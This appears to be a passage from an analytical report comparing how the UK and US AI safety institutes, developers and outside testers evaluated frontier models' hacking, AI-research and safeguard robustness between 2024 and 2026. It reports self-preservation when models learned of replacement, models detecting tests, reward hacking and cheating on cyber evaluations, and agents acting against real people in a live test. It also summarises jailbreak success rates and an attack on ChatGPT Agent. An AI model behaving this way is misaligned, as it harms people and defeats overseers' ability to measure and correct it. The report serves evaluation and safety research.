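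Solutions to old competition tasks are often online, so a model may have seen them in training. The UK institute wrote private tasks partly to avoid this. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones, as one would expect if it had seen some public solutions, but the private tasks may also have been harder. There were few tasks of either kind, they covered different skills, and the people who rated their difficulty knew which tasks were private. The institute took the small gap as some evidence that memorised answers hadn't distorted its overall conclusions.

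Testers can also build private tasks around a particular misuse that worries a government and that competition organizers have no reason to cover, though outsiders can't rerun these tasks. Anyone can check the US institute's result on Cybench, but readers have to trust the UK institute's difficulty ratings. The UK institute also warns that its tasks may not reflect the real work of people at each level.

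Reading transcripts helps evaluators find out why a model failed. In the first test, the UK institute found that Sonnet sometimes obtained the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. Staff counted those attempts as successes. They also found faults in the Python tool and in how the agent received the name of its target, and performance improved once they fixed them. Automated scoring would have recorded all of these problems as failures of the model.

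For o1, the US institute also had cyber experts from other agencies read transcripts, but it published only scores, not the experts' conclusions. OpenAI gave a fuller account of its own transcripts. It reported that o1 often began with a reasonable plan and corrected mistakes in its code, but sometimes carried out good ideas badly or stuck with a strategy that wasn't working.

Transcripts can also reveal successes that shouldn't count. OpenAI had caught o1-preview reward hacking on its hacking tasks, getting credit in a way the testers hadn't intended, but didn't see this with o1. The problem has since become common. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

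The most informative addition was a small test in which the UK institute had a person help Sonnet with three tasks it had failed. The helper could put hints in the prompt, or step in during an attempt to approve, edit or redirect the model's actions. The aim was to find the least help Sonnet needed to succeed.

Sonnet didn't succeed at any of the tasks. On the hardest, it consistently found two of three weaknesses but couldn't get through the third, which was the core of the task, even with more hints. On another, it couldn't write a working exploit even with the right strategy and an outline of the code. On the last, it produced a correct plan but couldn't carry it out.

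These failures are more informative than three zeros in an automated test. In an automated test, a model may score zero only because it misunderstood the task, which a person working with it could quickly clear up. Here, the person had done that and the model still failed. For these tasks at least, Sonnet would have been of limited use to someone who knew what to do but needed a model to do it. Three tasks are too few to generalise from, and the institutes didn't report a similar exercise for o1, although the British team listed more work of this kind among its plans.

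### Larger budgets and simulated networks

By 2026 the UK institute had doubled its set of short tasks and added cyber ranges, which are closer to a real attack. It has 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The ranges are simulated computer networks that a model has to work through in many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. Another, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system and takes seven.

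A capture-the-flag task tests one skill or a few at a time. A range tests whether a model can use many skills in sequence, keep track of what it has learned and recover when something goes wrong. The first two ranges were still easier than most real targets. The model started with access to the network, and UK AISI acknowledged in July 2026 that the ranges had no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts.

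How far a model gets on a range depends heavily on how long it may work, which testers measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Each doubling of computation added about the same amount of progress, and the institute saw no sign of this levelling off.

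In 2024, doubling Sonnet's limit from 50 messages to 100 made almost no difference to its Cybench score. The newer models gain much more from a larger budget, so a limit that did little harm in 2024 could now lead testers to greatly underestimate a model. A developer and a government that set different budgets could also get very different scores from the same model on the same tasks, which makes their results harder to compare.

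The UK institute deals with this by using two token budgets. To track progress over time, it limits each short task to 2.5 million tokens, though it knows this understates what the best models can do. On the ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably keep improving with more.

With the smaller budget, the institute estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one.

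Only a little over a third of the task times come from experts attempting the tasks, and the rest are estimates. The six longest tasks, which take an expert eight to 12 hours, have few recorded human times. But METR, which measures software tasks instead, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

Two models then solved nearly every task, so the suite couldn't show how much more they could do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the smaller budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and on the sixth once the institute lifted the limit.

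As with o1 and Sonnet, the ranking of these two models depends on the test. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert-level short tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, but a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's lead on the short tasks is doubtful, because The Decoder had earlier reported a score of about 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens. The difference between Mythos Preview's two scores is larger than the gap between the models. Reports of GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones also differ. Digital Watch reported two completions, and the institute later reported three.

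The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. The institute had tested an earlier version before release, and no model had completed that range at the time. A government that tests a model a few weeks early may therefore underestimate what its developer will have soon afterwards, as the institutes had warned about their early copy of o1.

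More realistic tests also carry risks. In August 2026, the institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during a hacking test. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and was ready to resume most testing at the end of September, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

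### GPT-6 Astra: a developer, a government and an outside tester

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the most recent model for which both the developer and the UK institute have published hacking results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and the institute published its results almost three months later, on 1 December. An outside company, Irregular, also tested the model.

OpenAI used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and tests whether it can develop a working exploit. It is one test that developers and governments still share. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also includes it, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two institutes ran it on Kimi K3.

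noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on it. The original test no longer distinguished between strong models, so OpenAI had also built a version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on that. A model is much less likely to have seen such recent vulnerabilities in training, so the difference looks like a larger version of the gap that the UK institute had suspected between public and private tasks. But the new tasks may also be harder, and we can't separate the two explanations from these scores alone. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing.

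The UK institute instead tested the models on Zero Energy, a cyber range it had built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as a company network with proper security controls. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a network with a reviewed security design and no deliberate way in. The models therefore had to find a way in that the builders hadn't planted, without the guarantee of a solution that a capture-the-flag task provides.

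EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other one. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so members of the public shouldn't expect the same results from the released versions.

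Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found Astra much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the results did not separate the two models as cleanly. The company's FrontierCyber suite tests whether a model can find unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
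| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench, complete attacks | 27% | 59% |

The difficulty labels didn't predict the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Different tasks can be difficult for models and for people, which is a reason for caution about labels such as "apprentice" in the British tests of 2024.

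In 2024 the three suites disagreed because the models were close in ability. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is large enough that the British and private tests agree on which is better, despite using different tasks. But a reader who saw only the 39% on recent vulnerabilities might think that GPT-6 Astra usually fails at hacking, while one who saw only Zero Energy might think that it can break into anything. Both results can be right, because writing an exploit for one particular vulnerability can be harder than getting into a network that offers many possible routes.

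The UK institute's result also prompted the NCSC to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. A developer can publish a warning too, but it lacks a government agency's standing with the hospitals, councils and companies that need to act on it.

### How far abilities have moved since 2024

The British tests give the longest public record of progress.

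| When | Result in the UK institute's tests |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Sonnet solved 36–46% of apprentice tasks within ten attempts |
| Before April 2025 | No model had solved an expert-level task |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview solved about 73% of expert-level tasks and was the first to complete The Last Ones |
| May 2026 | A newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured simulated network in every completed run |

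In two years, the best models went from failing more than half of the tasks meant for entry-level professionals to breaking into a network that specialists had tried to secure. The scores aren't directly comparable, since the institute replaced many of its tasks and allowed much larger budgets. Some of the progress comes from letting models work for longer, but those gains are still relevant to risk because an attacker can pay for a larger budget too.

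OpenAI has changed how it releases its models accordingly. It rated o1 low risk for hacking and released it without special limits on that ability. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to give a group of testers first access to the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, then widen access for defensive work.

Such limits don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK institute found in July 2026 that two of the strongest, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautioned that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

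## Software and AI development: several testers, little agreement on what to measure

Tests of software and AI development have no common goal, unlike hacking tests, where the goal is to break into something. Writing software is harmless in itself, and testers worry about different things it might lead to. In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI were concerned about models that help improve other AI, partly because AI is changing so fast that safety research struggles to keep up. Such a model could also help someone build a specialised hacking system, even if it couldn't do the hacking itself.

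OpenAI tested similar skills under the heading of model autonomy. It was concerned about misuse that could adapt to its surroundings and evade shutdown, and about models that could copy themselves elsewhere, improve themselves or acquire resources. In 2024 the testers chose tasks that reflected these different concerns.

| Tester | Tests | Example | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | Nine tasks from MLAgentBench | Identify marine wildlife in undersea photographs | Progress from a starting solution towards the best human one |
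| UK institute | 14 families of tasks | Repair a faulty Linux server | Share of attempts that succeed |
| OpenAI | Job interview questions, software repairs, machine learning competitions and resource acquisition tasks | Open a cloud account and start a machine with a powerful AI chip | Varies by test |
| METR | Multi-step tasks in virtual environments | Work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by experiment | Comparison with people given a set time |
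| Anthropic | Software engineering tasks | Not published | Not published |

Anthropic gave no scores for the tasks it used to assess Sonnet's autonomy, so the 2024 comparison is mostly between the other four.

### The US institute's score

MLAgentBench is a public collection of 13 machine learning problems. The US institute left out four because they had little or no starter code, so the agent would have spent much of its time on setup. In most of the remaining nine, the agent trains a model to predict something, such as house prices. In one, it has to make a language model run faster.

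Each task has its own measure, such as accuracy or speed, so the institute converted the results to a common scale:

normalised score = (score − baseline) / (best human score − baseline)

The baseline is the result of the starter code or of a very simple method, such as always making the same prediction. The best human score is the top entry on a public leaderboard, or the highest possible score if there's no leaderboard. For example, suppose the starter code labels 50% of photographs correctly and the best human entry labels 90%. An agent that reaches 70% has closed half the gap, so its normalised score is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 50%. The institute limited scores to between 0% and 100%, so an agent that made the program worse would get 0%, as would one that submitted nothing.

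This scale compares each result with the best entry anyone made, so a score of 50% doesn't mean half as good as a typical engineer. The scale also magnifies small differences on some tasks. If the baseline were 78% and the best human score 80%, one extra percentage point of accuracy would add 50 points to the score.

Both joint reports credit an earlier OpenAI evaluation, which scored MLAgentBench relative to humans, with inspiring this procedure. The US institute wrote its own implementation, so it wouldn't have copied any errors in OpenAI's code, but its version could share a weakness in the underlying idea. A government's method can therefore come from a developer's even when the two test a model separately. By the time of o1, OpenAI was reporting a different machine learning benchmark.

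### Why the two American results can't be compared

Sonnet's average normalised score was 57%. The best reference model, the June version of Sonnet, scored 48% according to the summary but 46% according to the detailed results. The institute didn't consider the difference between the two Sonnet versions statistically significant. The figures for GPT-4o are more inconsistent, with a published average of 23% although its nine task scores average 34%.

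A month later, o1 scored 48%, compared with 49% for the best reference model. Anyone who put the two reports side by side might conclude that o1 was clearly worse than Sonnet. But the institute had rerun Sonnet alongside o1, and this time Sonnet also scored 49%. The June version fell even further, from 46% to 30%. The conditions had changed considerably:

| | Test of Sonnet | Test of o1 |
|---|---|---|
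| Attempts at each task | 5 | 10 |
| Messages per attempt | 60 | 100 |
| Time for running tools | Up to 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Earliest submission | After 20 messages | After 25 messages or 30 minutes of tool time |
| Tasks in the detailed results | 9 | 8 |

The detailed results for o1 leave out the house-price task, although the text still refers to nine tasks. That omission doesn't explain Sonnet's lower score, since its average in the first test would have been 58% without that task. Doubling the number of attempts shouldn't lower an average either, and extra messages should raise it.

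The shorter running time is a more likely cause. Training a model can take hours, and in the first test the institute found only that most attempts finished within four hours. Sonnet's score on one image-classification task fell from 79% to 53%. Chance also played a part, especially since the first test used only five attempts. The June version's score fell from 47% to 3% on speeding up a language model, but rose from 12% to 48% on another task.

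o1 looked better when the institute counted only the best of ten attempts at each task. It then averaged 81%, compared with 78% for o1-preview and 73% for Sonnet, though the differences are small relative to the uncertainty. The best-of-ten figure matters more for AI developers, who can run many experiments and keep the best.

### The British tasks

Each of the UK institute's task families contains several versions of one kind of problem, and just over half the families came from METR. The tasks would take experts between five minutes and 20 hours each, according to METR's timings and the institute's own estimates. The table gives average success rates for single attempts.

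| | First test: Sonnet | First test: best reference model | Second test: o1 | Second test: best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% (Sonnet) |
| Machine learning | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% (Sonnet) |
| General reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% (o1-preview) |

The machine learning scores are based on very little evidence. They cover two task families, fixing a faulty training run and removing duplicates from a million sentence pairs. o1 succeeded in one of 30 attempts, and Sonnet's drop from 5% to 2% reflects one fewer success.

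Sonnet's average score rose from 66% to 75% on the six software task families that both tests included. Its overall software score barely changed, from 66% to 67%, because the second test added a much harder family. In that family, the agent had to keep a program working after the agent was shut down, while an adversary tried to stop the program. Sonnet succeeded in 21% of attempts and o1 in 11%. The report on o1 still refers to 14 families, but the results list 17.

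o1's software score suffered from one family in particular, Bugged Tools, which tests whether a model notices that a tool is giving wrong results. It succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 72% for Sonnet. The early version of o1 had trouble with tools generally, so this may say little about its skill as a programmer. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI list Bugged Tools under general reasoning, but the published averages work out only if it counts as software engineering. Without it, o1's deficit to Sonnet shrinks from 17 points to 12.

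As in the American test, o1 gained more than Sonnet from repeated attempts. On tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, o1 averaged 55% on a single attempt and Sonnet 58%. Within ten attempts, o1 solved 84% of the tasks and Sonnet 81%. These differences are too small to rank the models, but both institutes' results suggest that o1 was less consistent than Sonnet rather than less able.

The UK institute also read some of Sonnet's transcripts. On the duplicate-removal task, Sonnet tried a wider range of solutions than the other models. But it didn't test its programs on a small part of the data or check which steps were slow, as a careful engineer would. Sonnet's scores in the first test may be slightly wrong, because the institute had trouble telling technical faults from failures by the model.

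### OpenAI's autonomy tests

OpenAI's easiest tests used 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems based on its interviews for research engineers. o1 did better than GPT-4o on both. But interview problems take about an hour, and OpenAI pointed out that real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year.

SWE-bench Verified is closer to ordinary work. It gives a model a description of a real software bug and the project's code, then uses hidden tests to check the fix. o1 fixed 40.9% of the 500 bugs and o1-preview fixed 41.3%. o1 couldn't run code or edit files by itself, so OpenAI used Agentless, a publicly available scaffold. OpenAI thought a better scaffold would probably raise the score.

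MLE-bench, which OpenAI developed, is the nearest equivalent to the US institute's test. In both, an agent builds machine learning systems, and its results are compared with those of human competitors. MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle and counts how often the agent would have won at least a bronze medal. The time limit for each attempt is usually 24 hours, 12 times the US institute's limit for o1. With ten attempts, o1-preview won a medal in 37% of competitions, 13 percentage points more than o1. In the US institute's test, also with ten attempts, o1 did better than o1-preview, but by only three points.

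None of these tests measures whether a model could acquire resources, so OpenAI also set tasks such as renting a powerful AI chip and setting up a particular language model on a server. o1 did well on simplified steps but completed none of the full tasks. The automated grader had passed some attempts, but OpenAI's staff read them and found major parts missing. In several, for example, the agent had used an easier model than the one specified.

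OpenAI rated o1 low risk for autonomy, the same rating it gave o1-preview. Neither OpenAI's scores nor the governments' single-attempt averages showed any sign of an advance over o1-preview.

### METR's finding on o1

METR rated o1 more highly after testing an earlier version of the model on METR's own suite of multi-step tasks. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having it choose among six options at each step. With these changes, o1 did better than Sonnet had with the simple scaffold, and about as well as people given two hours for each attempt.

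Only o1 had the adapted scaffold, and Sonnet might have improved with it too, so METR's result doesn't establish that o1 was the better model. The result does show how much the scaffold mattered, and METR didn't think it had reached o1's limit. It estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, meaning they came from problems such as incorrect tool use rather than a lack of ability. If a model fails 50 of 100 attempts and 35 of those failures are spurious, its success rate without those problems could be anywhere from 50% to 85%, depending on how many of the 35 it would have completed.

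METR had other reasons for caution. Its first efforts to adapt the scaffold had brought a large improvement, so further work might bring more. It didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. And o1 had solved a task that METR had never seen a public model solve, in which it had to work out an environment's hidden rules by experiment.

The UK institute had adapted many of its tasks from METR's, yet it found o1 well behind Sonnet at software engineering. Elicitation probably explains part of the difference in results, though the two suites also differed. The UK institute only corrected serious errors in its scaffold for these tasks, while METR went on to improve the model's performance. Reading transcripts also changed the conclusions, leading OpenAI to reject apparent successes and METR to discount apparent failures.

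METR's comparison with people is easier to interpret than a share of tasks solved, but it depends on good data on how people perform. The talk *METR Updates & Research Directions* describes a set of AI research tasks for which METR had collected about 44 days of work by human experts. METR gives such tasks an unusual twist so that a model can't repeat a published solution. One task is to build a language model without using division or exponentiation.

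### Measurement in late 2026

METR now reports a model's time horizon, which is like the UK institute's measure for hacking but uses the length of task that the model completes half the time. A January 2026 update, summarised in *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at five hours and 20 minutes, up from four hours and 49 minutes under METR's previous method.

Anthropic now publishes the kind of results it left out in 2024. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it compares scores on five AI research tasks with the hours of human work it considers equivalent.

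| Task | Highest mark | Human work equivalent | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 300 times faster | 40 hours | 285 | 431 |
| Forecasting (lower is better) | Error below 5.3 | 40 hours | 5.80 | 4.51 |
| Speeding up language model training | More than 4 times faster | 4–8 hours | 26 | 70 |
| Training a four-legged robot | Score above 12 | 4 hours | 19.9 | 29.6 |
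| Writing a novel compiler | 90% of complex tests | 40 hours | 76% | 85% |

Mythos 5 passed the highest mark on every task except the compiler one. Anthropic had used these tasks to rule out the ability to automate AI research. They can serve that purpose only while models fail them, so Anthropic no longer considers them critical to its decisions.

It relies instead on what happens inside the company. It judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed its threshold because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, and because the model didn't seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. This assessment is closer to the real concern than a compiler test, but a government can't repeat it without information about how the company works, even if it has access to the model.

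Government results on this subject have become scarce. The UK institute included software engineering in its December 2025 review of AI trends, but neither institute appears to have published a pre-deployment test of AI research ability in 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities. The following month, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) that the government hadn't released the framework, so outsiders couldn't check whether it also covered AI research.

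Few tests have been published, but the UK institute still appears interested in this area. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during AI development. A test shortly before public release may come too late for those risks, since a developer can use a new model in its own research long before anyone else has access to it.

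## Weaknesses in safeguards that government testers found

When government testers examine safeguards, they try to get past a model's protections against misuse. If they succeed, the developer learns of a specific weakness that it can fix before an attacker uses it. By contrast, when a government repeats a developer's test of a model's hacking or biology capabilities, it usually gets another score, which may support the developer's result or cast doubt on it but seldom gives the developer anything to fix.

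One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard has a weakness, but a failed attack shows little, because the next team may try something else. A second team can therefore be useful even if the first did its job well.

Most of these tests use jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all harmful requests.

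### The 2024 test of Sonnet

Both institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards before its release. The UK institute used three sets of harmful requests. The first came from HarmBench, a public collection, and covered illegal activities, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and cybercrime. The second was a private set, written by the institute with advice from Britain's Home Office, of requests for direct help with crimes such as fraud. The third was AgentHarm, which the institute had developed with the security company Gray Swan. It gives the model harmful tasks that require several steps and tools. The tools are simulated, so the model can't do any real damage.

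For the first two sets, a language model judged whether each answer complied with the request. An answer counted as compliant if Sonnet gave relevant help, even if the help was inaccurate. For every combination of model, attack and question set, staff checked at least 80 answers that the judge had marked as compliant. They agreed with the judge more than 90% of the time for the main attack on the upgraded Sonnet, and more than 95% of the time otherwise.

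UK AISI had developed its main attack for the June version of Sonnet, using a publicly known technique, and didn't adapt it to the upgraded version. US AISI and UK AISI report that the upgraded Sonnet still complied with 77.8% of the HarmBench requests on a single attempt, and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. The figures for the private requests were 71.8% and 85.3%. If each attempt at every private request had a 71.8% chance of success, about 99.8% of the requests would have succeeded within five attempts. The safeguards must therefore have consistently blocked a minority of requests. A simple attack raised compliance on AgentHarm from 12.9% to 84.4%.

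Some jailbreaks make the model less capable, so the answers they get are of little use. To check for this, the institute applied the main attack to harmless graduate-level science questions. Sonnet's accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

The US institute also had a model score how helpful Sonnet's answers to HarmBench requests were, from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptional). When the institute made the requests directly, 98% of the answers scored 1. Under each of four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5. The scoring model had no correct answers to compare with, so a high score doesn't prove that the instructions would work.

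The grader gave the same score as staff on 32 of 50 answers and came within one point on 47. It may do worse on other answers, because staff had adjusted it to match their scores on those 50. The grader was a private version of Sonnet without safety training, which the institute chose because an ordinary model might refuse to grade harmful material. Only Anthropic could have supplied this version, so the independent test of Anthropic's safeguards depended on the company's help.

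The UK institute concluded that Sonnet's safeguards wouldn't reliably stop determined people from getting harmful answers. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other public models. Anthropic must have expected its model to be open to jailbreaks in general, but the institutes told it before release that particular attacks still worked. Neither the joint report nor Anthropic's addendum describes any fix that followed. The report on o1 has no section on safeguards, so the two models can't be compared on this point.

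### Why Anthropic's refusal rates looked better

Anthropic had tested refusals with toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and the upgraded Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of them. A reader of the addendum would conclude that the model refuses about nine in ten harmful requests, but the joint report shows that someone with a known jailbreak could get it to answer most. The results differ because Anthropic tested responses to ordinary users who ask for something harmful, while the institutes tested responses to people trying to get around the model's safeguards.

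The two kinds of test also disagree on whether the upgrade made Sonnet's safeguards stronger. On WildChat, the share of toxic prompts that it failed to refuse tripled, from 3.6% for the June version to 10.8%. In exchange, it wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts from the same collection, 5.3% instead of 11%. The UK institute's results depended on the attack:

| Attack and requests | June version complied | Upgraded version complied |
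|---|---|---|
| Main attack, HarmBench, one attempt | 98.7% | 77.8% |
| Main attack, private requests, one attempt | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Second attack, HarmBench, one attempt | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| Second attack, HarmBench, five attempts | 35.7% | 60.7% |
| Third attack, other requests, 20 attempts | 53% | 19% |

The upgraded version resisted the main attack better, but the institute had designed that attack for the earlier version, so the improvement may only mean that the attack was less suited to the new one. The second attack worked better on the upgraded version and the third worked worse, so a single refusal rate isn't enough to rank the two versions.

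Anthropic's own red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, also tested Sonnet in 14 policy areas and six languages. The team found slightly less harmful behaviour than in the June version and acknowledged that the model struggled with some nuanced requests. The company published no numbers from this work, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic already knew of what the institutes found.

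### Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent

The evidence that governments find things developers missed is stronger for 2025. On 12 September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses the two institutes found in their systems.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the clearest case. It concerns ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, including on websites where the user has logged in. US CAISI had early access to the product and later tested the released version. It found two security vulnerabilities that OpenAI calls novel. In some circumstances, they could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

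The institute at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. A team with expertise in both conventional cybersecurity and AI then developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. The institute reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

An automated test with a fixed list of tasks would probably not have found this, since the institute's experts realized that it mattered only on a second look. The work also went beyond pre-deployment testing, as OpenAI's account suggests that the institute found the vulnerabilities in a product already in use. Some users may therefore have been exposed until the fix. The vulnerabilities endangered the product's users, whereas dangerous capability evaluations assess the harm a user could do to others.

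### Biological safeguards and Anthropic's classifiers

The UK institute worked with OpenAI for longer, and on a subject closer to that of the developers' own safety tests. In May 2025 it began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tried again. The teams met about once a week.

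The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed some of its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and further trained some of its classifiers, which are models that screen other models' inputs or outputs for harmful content. Some of the weaknesses were in how OpenAI had configured its products, and could let harmful material pass without triggering any check. Testing a model by itself can't reveal these problems, because they arise from how a company connects the model to the systems around it.

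According to OpenAI, the UK institute believed the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns. The British team still found weaknesses, though OpenAI doesn't say which testing came first or whether other testers found some of the same problems.

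Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks, including before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes found a range of weaknesses before and after those releases. After they developed a universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness behind it. This is probably the most valuable result in either company's account, because fixing only that jailbreak would have left similar ones working.

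The companies gave the testers much more than the access an ordinary customer has:

| Access | OpenAI, to the UK institute | Anthropic, to both institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Models with protections removed | Yes | Yes |
| Internal rules on prohibited content | Yes | Yes |
| View inside the monitoring | The monitors' written reasoning | The classifiers' scores |
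| List of known weaknesses | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Contact | About weekly | Daily at critical times |

UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and says this access improved its tests. With such access, a tester can see which protection stopped a request and how close the request came to getting through, rather than only that it failed, so a few weeks of work can cover much more.

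Real attackers don't have this access, so the findings are a poor guide to the danger they pose. OpenAI had even switched off the system that bans abusive accounts, and it notes that some of the weaknesses would have been much harder to find from outside. The tests helped find weaknesses to fix, but they couldn't measure how secure the released products were.

### A few hours against a thousand

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went only to selected partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Their shared system card includes a statement by the UK institute on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, alongside results from other testers.

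Another test was a bug bounty, in which Anthropic and Gray Swan pay outsiders who find ways past the safeguards. By 5 June, participants in its public part had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and got past the safeguards on only two tasks, both among the simpler ones.

The UK institute found a jailbreak within a few hours. The jailbreak got the model to answer individual questions about offensive hacking, such as how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days of work, the institute sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably get it to complete long ones.

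Differences between the tests make these results less contradictory. Participants in the bounty had to get the model to complete whole tasks, which is harder than getting an answer to one question. The public part of the bounty also used a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind similar safeguards. The UK institute warned that its test was rushed and that the time it took shouldn't be used to compare Fable 5 with other models. Still, the institute quickly found a partial way through safeguards that the system card describes as extremely difficult to break.

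Anthropic had expected the safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. They failed much sooner on single questions, though they still blocked most of what an attacker would want an agent to do. The company released Fable 5 while the institute was still testing it. It said it would keep improving the safeguards but didn't describe a specific fix for this jailbreak.

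### Tests of how models behave

Since 2025 the UK institute has also tested whether Anthropic's models act against the wishes of the people they work for (misalignment). These tests are relevant to safeguards because companies rely partly on monitoring to catch bad behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of monitoring, or can hide its actions, monitoring protects less than it seems to.

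The institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic published the system card before the end of the month. In that time the institute tested how the model behaved in invented scenarios, including some in which it learned that it would be replaced. In 16.6% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 said without prompting that it might be in a test, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. It acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Opus 4.1.

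The first result makes the second harder to trust, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic already knew about this problem, because it had seen Sonnet 4.5 refuse or voice similar suspicions in about 13% of the transcripts from its own automated audit. Apollo Research found the same tendency. The British tests were also built partly on Anthropic's tools and scenarios, so their agreement with Anthropic's results is weaker confirmation than two separately designed tests would give.

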